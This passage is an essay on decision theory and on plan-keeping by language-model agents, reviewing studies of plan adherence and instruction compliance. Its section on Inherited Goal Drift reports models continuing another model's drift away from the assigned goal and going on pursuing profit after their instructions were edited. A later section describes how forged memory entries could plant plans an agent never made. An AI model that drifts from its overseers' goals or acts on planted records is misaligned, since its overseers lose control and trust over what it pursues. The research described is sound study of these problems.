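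But counting forgone options isn't enough if the agent learns something. In another version of the story, the student finds out after the first day whether the exam is hard or easy. She plans to study on the second day, but whichever she learns, she then prefers to play. Halpern and Leung give conditions on her beliefs that would rule out this reversal. If her beliefs don't meet them, remembering her options won't keep her to the plan, and she has to be resolute or bind herself.

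### Resolute, or just attached to its history?

Bäuerle and Ott suggest that we can see their controller as consistent throughout. On this reading, the designer sets the controller's risk aversion by choosing a threshold rather than a percentage. The controller then dislikes total losses above the threshold and is indifferent to those below it. After each loss, it applies the same attitude to what is left of its allowance, so when it gambles after losing 10, it is still acting on the preference it started with.

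This works if the controller uses the same threshold in every problem. But a controller that starts from a percentage has to work out a new threshold for each one. Suppose the first loss had been 10 for certain. Taking the 3 would then give a CVaR of 13, and gambling would give 15. The best plan would be to take the 3, even though the controller's running loss and options would be the same.

| Controller | First loss was 0 or 10, and came out as 10 | First loss was certain to be 10 |
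| --- | --- | --- |
| Always uses a threshold of 10 | gambles | gambles |
| Minimises CVaR at 50% from the start | gambles | takes the 3 |
| Minimises CVaR at 50% afresh at each choice | takes the 3 | takes the 3 |

The controller in the first row bases its choice only on its total loss. The choice of the one in the second row depends on a first loss of 0 that can no longer happen, so it violates separability even if we count the running loss as part of what it faces. This fits both Machina's view that past risks still count and McClennen's view that the agent is keeping to a plan.

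What the program stores can help decide between them. If it keeps a full description of the initial problem and recalculates its threshold at each step, it resembles Machina's agent. If it keeps only the allowance, it has no record of the risks it has borne, and it gambles because of a number left over from an earlier calculation. That is closer to following a plan. But the number is more flexible than a stored instruction to gamble. If someone unexpectedly offers a sure loss of 2 instead, the controller compares an excess of 2 with one of 2.5 and accepts, which lowers its CVaR, measured from the start, to 12.

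Resolute choice also requires a preference against the planned action, and it is hard to find one in this program. Applying CVaR afresh after the first loss would rank the sure 3 above the gamble, but the program never does this. Its designers could add a routine that makes this calculation at every step, while the allowance still determines the action. The routine would rank the gamble lower and the program would still take it, but a ranking that never affects what the program does may not be a preference.

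## Language-model agents with stored plans

The risk-averse controller stores its plan as a number that determines its next action. An agent built on a language model usually stores its plan as text, and nothing forces the model to act on it. Software sends the model a text, and the model replies with an action, such as a search or a file edit. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have measured how often these agents follow a plan, but it is much less clear whether any agent has followed one when it preferred to do something else.

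### How the agent remembers

A model's weights stay the same throughout a task, so a plan can influence a later choice only if it is in the model's context (the text the model reads at that point) or if other software acts on it.

The simplest memory is a context that holds the plan and everything that has happened since. This takes a lot of computing because the model rereads its history at every call. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents building browser games reread 39 to 49 tokens of history for every token (roughly a word) of new text.

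When the context fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary, which may leave out the plan or the reasons for it. The software did this several times in each of the game builds. The agents in those builds kept a written plan and a progress ledger outside the context, which they could reread after a summary.

Ordinary code can also store the plan and give the model its next step, so the agent doesn't depend on the model finding the plan in a long text.

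### Do agents follow written plans?

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. The runs used four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on 497 bugs from one benchmark and 266 from a harder one. The standard plan has four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix.

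Each run's score was the cube root of the product of three fractions. These measure what share of the planned steps the agent took, what share it took in the right order, and how far it kept to the kinds of steps in the plan. A run that reproduces the bug before looking through the code gets 1, 3/4 and 1, for a score of about 0.91. A run that skips both tests gets 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for a score of about 0.63.

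Every model fixed fewer bugs when the plan was removed and more when it was repeated every five steps. But a plan without the reproduction step was generally worse than no plan.

Some of the agents' apparent obedience to the plan was habit. Devstral-small took most of the standard steps even without a plan. To separate plan from habit, Liu and colleagues told the agents to fix the bug first and then write a test that reproduced it, but Devstral-small still wrote the test first. The plan did change what the DeepSeek models did. Without one, they mostly went straight from reading the code to changing it, whereas with the standard plan they often wrote a test that reproduced the bug, though sometimes before reading the code.

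Many programmers also keep a file of standing instructions for agents, which is closer to a policy than a plan because it applies to every task. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against the changes that three coding agents made to public software projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the average. Agents always followed some instructions and never followed others.

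In these two studies, people wrote the plans and instructions. In the game-building benchmark, an agent wrote its own plan before an agent using the same model carried it out. The benchmark has 108 games, and a typical build took several hours and about a thousand calls to the model. Bai and colleagues divided each run into quarters, sampled up to eight actions from each, and had other language models judge whether each action served the goal and whether it followed the original plan. On the largest games, the results were:

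| Model | Served the goal, first quarter | Served the goal, last quarter | Followed the plan, first quarter | Followed the plan, last quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 96.2% | 100% | 98.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan late in the run mostly because someone had approved additions to the game after it wrote the plan, which counts as revising the plan on new information. When Kimi K3 lapsed, it mostly broke rules about how to work, for example by starting to code when told only to plan.

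These percentages are less precise than they look. The judges saw about 8% of the actions. Two of them agreed on 92.3% of their judgements about the goal, but they called almost everything aligned, so they would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance. Still, a large drift away from the goal would be hard to miss in such a sample, and the judges didn't find one.

### Taking the plan away

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a much larger effect for a plan held in code. The agent plays interactive puzzle games whose rules it has to discover. Code compiles a plan from what the agent has established so far, and the part of the system that picks actions consults this plan. Arjmandi measured how often the agent abandoned the plan, meaning that it neither took the plan's action nor reached its target. The abandonment rate was 0 with the plan store on and 1 with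 it off.

The evidence is thin, with three runs in each condition, all on one game. One of the three runs without the store had no plan to measure against. The agent also did not complete a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

A bigger problem is that, without the store, the agent never saw the plan it "abandoned". The code still worked out the plan that the full system would have adopted, to compare the agent's actions with it, but hid it from the model, so the agent had made no resolution to break. The result shows that the store guides the agent, but not that an agent without one forgets its plans. To test that, one could show every agent the plan at the start and then keep presenting it to only half of them. Liu and colleagues' reminders come closer to such a test, and their effect was much smaller.

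### How far ahead to commit

An agent can also commit to more or less of a plan before it sees its surroundings. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that plan all the way to the goal, guessing whatever they can't see, with agents that plan only as far as they have observed. The study tested three models (Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) on 100 mazes of nine rooms. The agent knew which room contained a coin but not how the rooms connected. Some of the agents that planned to the goal also received hints, for example that one room lies east of another 86% of the time.

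The table gives averages per maze over the three models. An attempt fails when the agent tries a move that isn't possible.

| Agent | Failed attempts, coin 2 rooms away | Calls to the model, coin 2 rooms away | Failed attempts, coin 5–6 rooms away | Calls to the model, coin 5–6 rooms away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short plans | 0.02 | 3.14 | 0.07 | 6.62 |
| Long plans | 1.93 | 2.93 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
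| Long plans with hints | 0.83 | 1.83 | 2.87 | 3.87 |

Nearly all the agents eventually found the coin. Agents with long plans called the model somewhat less often but made many more wrong moves, and hints reduced both numbers. The agents with short plans never received hints, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage in the last row comes from committing to a long plan and how much comes from the hints.

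The agent makes a new plan as soon as a move fails, and until then it has no particular reason to want to do anything else, so this kind of commitment isn't resoluteness. The experiment is about when it is worth stopping to look.

### The pull of the agent's own record

An agent may have no plan in its context but still have a record of what it chose. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether such a record makes a model reluctant to change its mind. In 2,000 questions, they asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked it for a final answer, usually with advice from a fictitious second model. They let the model see its first answer only some of the time.

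| Condition | Changed its answer when the first was hidden | Changed its answer when the first was visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Advice against the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the context | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same reluctance. The most striking result is in the last row, where the same sort of record had no effect when Gemma took it to be someone else's.

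Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. The model seems to have kept the answer because it now rated it as more likely to be right, rather than out of commitment to a past decision.

A record can also lead a model away from its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a stock-trading simulation while other messages urged them to cut emissions. They scored drift from 0 (the whole budget went to the assigned goal) to 1 (the whole budget went to the other goal) and ran each set-up ten times. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models hardly did.

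The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. Some of the other models seemed to recognise the right goal but did not fully pursue it.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own records. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before acting switched to lowering emissions, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

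The potential addict could infer his plan from his past choices only if those choices had come from a plan. A model that inherits GPT-4o-mini's record and treats it as a guide makes the same inference when it isn't justified. In the last experiment, the models that kept pursuing profit were continuing a pattern after the instruction behind it was gone.

### When would following a plan be resolute?

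To show that a model is choosing resolutely, an experimenter has to find a decision point where the model's local preference opposes its plan, measure that preference, and see the model follow the plan anyway. None of these studies does all three. Devstral-small's habit of testing first conflicted with the reordered plan, but the model followed its habit instead of the plan.

Language models should be easier to test than people. In the experiments on people, researchers had to infer what a subject would have done without a plan, but they can copy a model at any node and delete part of its history. Kumaran and colleagues did this when they hid a model's first answer from it, although the model had no plan and was judging a fact.

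The same method would work for the two-stage Allais gamble if someone found a model that planned before the draw to take the million, but preferred the gamble when it faced the choice after a white ball with no history. The experimenter would make three copies of the model at the later node and leave different information in each copy's context.

| Chooser | The plan and the urn | The urn only | Neither |
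| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive or sophisticated | gambles | gambles | gambles |
| Machina's agent | takes the million | takes the million | gambles |
| McClennen's agent | takes the million | gambles | gambles |

Offering a fourth copy the chance to pay before the draw to fix its choice would separate the naive from the sophisticated.

There seems to be no published test that sorts language models into naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers, although one would be easy to miss in a literature this large and new. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose for a user between $100 now and another amount one month to five years later, and calculates the interest rate their choices imply. Because one reward is always immediate, the test can't show whether a preference reverses as both rewards get closer. The model also never has a plan to keep. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency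 for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) compares naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents, but these are mathematical agents, not language models.

A practical obstacle is that models may not have stable preferences for a plan to oppose. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire of choices between sooner and later rewards, then probed for the exact point at which each model switched. The models were extremely biased towards the present in some conditions and surprisingly patient in others. A wider test gave 30 models 960 prompts each, varying the order, labels and framing of the options as well as the rewards and delays. If a model's choice changes when the options swap places, a difference between copies with and without a plan might just be a reaction to different text, so the experimenter would have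 to repeat the comparison with many wordings.

A clean result from the copies could show that the model violates separability because of its plan, but not whether the model acted against its preference or the plan changed that preference. Kumaran and colleagues measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible replies, and its answer comes from the same probabilities. By that measure, a model can act against its preference only when random sampling happens to pick a less probable reply. Asking the model what it would rather do would give a separate measure, but only if its reports were reliable.

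### Does training on whole episodes favour good plans?

Liu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1 behaved erratically under changed plans because its training optimised for short-term reward, though they didn't test this. An obvious remedy is to reward the model only for the result of a complete run of a task.

This should teach a model to accept a loss now for a larger benefit later. But it usually gives a model that remembers the whole episode no reason to become resolute, because an expected utility maximiser with perfect recall never prefers to depart from its best plan.

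Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a supervisor with a reward of this kind. Their agents answer questions by searching, and tend to drift through steps that each look reasonable. For example, one agent found the actress it needed and then made three more searches about the same film. During training, the supervisor tries several interventions at the same point in an earlier run. The agent finishes the task after each one, and training reinforces the interventions that lead to better final results. Across seven sets of questions, the trained supervisor raised performance by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task, compared with 1.84 points for the same model without training. Judging steps by the final result therefore seems to help against drift, although here it was used to train a supervisor, not the agent that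 has to keep to the task.

However, this training compares only continuations from a point the agent has already reached. Earlier events are the same for every continuation and don't affect the comparison, so the method has something like separability built in. This matters when a plan benefits the agent only because someone predicts that the agent will carry it out.

Suppose a model plays Parfit's hitchhiker many times. Getting home is worth $1,000 to it, and the driver asks for $100. To decide whether to help, the driver runs a separate copy of the model, whose choices play no part in the training, and sees whether it pays. If the model pays with probability q, its average result is

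q × (1,000 − 100q).

This is highest when q = 1, where it equals $900. But among episodes where the model gets home, it ends with $900 if it pays and $1,000 if it doesn't. So a training method that reinforces choices from higher-scoring episodes will teach it not to pay, and the driver will then leave it in the desert. A method that tries complete policies and keeps the one with the best average will teach it to pay.

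Both methods score whole episodes, so whether training produces a model that keeps this kind of plan depends on whether the training compares policies or only the choices at a decision node.

### False and altered records

A sophisticated agent doesn't need to consult a record of its plan, so a false record can't mislead it. A resolute agent is more vulnerable, because anyone who can edit its memory can give it a plan it never made. Other kinds of memory have the same weakness. A false entry in the set stored by Thornley's policy would make an agent refuse good options, and changing the risk-averse controller's allowance from 0 to 2 would make it take the sure loss instead of the gamble.

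Kumaran and colleagues tried one such forgery. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of advice, but changed its real answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was clearly checking the record against the question. But it kept the false answer about a quarter of the time on a task it could do perfectly, and a plan is much harder to check when the reasons for it are no longer in the context. The study's finding about authorship also suggests that a forged entry would have more influence if it appeared to be the agent's own.

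Records also go wrong without an attacker. In some of Huang and colleagues' mazes, the model wrote a formal description of its situation, and a separate program used it to compute a route. DeepSeek-Flash often forgot to update its own location in the description. When it planned only from what it had observed, this error caused 1.52 of its 1.59 failed attempts per maze. When Gemini-3-Flash planned all the way to the coin, it contradicted known facts 0.47 times per maze without hints and 0.79 times with them. In some cases, it restored a likely connection after seeing that it wasn't there. The hints were accurate as statistics, and Huang and colleagues didn't test false ones.

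Arjmandi's system guards against bad entries by allowing the model only to propose claims. Code accepts a claim only if a prediction logged before the agent acted matches what happened, and it can add to the log but never overwrite it. Mistakes in the code can still corrupt the record. An early bug credited 96 clicks in a single run to the wrong object, which then showed up as drift that hadn't occurred.

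This kind of check works for claims about the world, but observing a game or a maze cannot confirm that the agent once adopted a plan. The agent could instead check who wrote the entry, if its software keeps a trustworthy log. It could also work out again which plan it would have chosen, as the absent-minded driver can from the payoffs. But if it can do that with little effort, it hardly needs the stored plan. A stored plan saves the most effort when it was hard to work out, which is also when the agent has to take it on trust.
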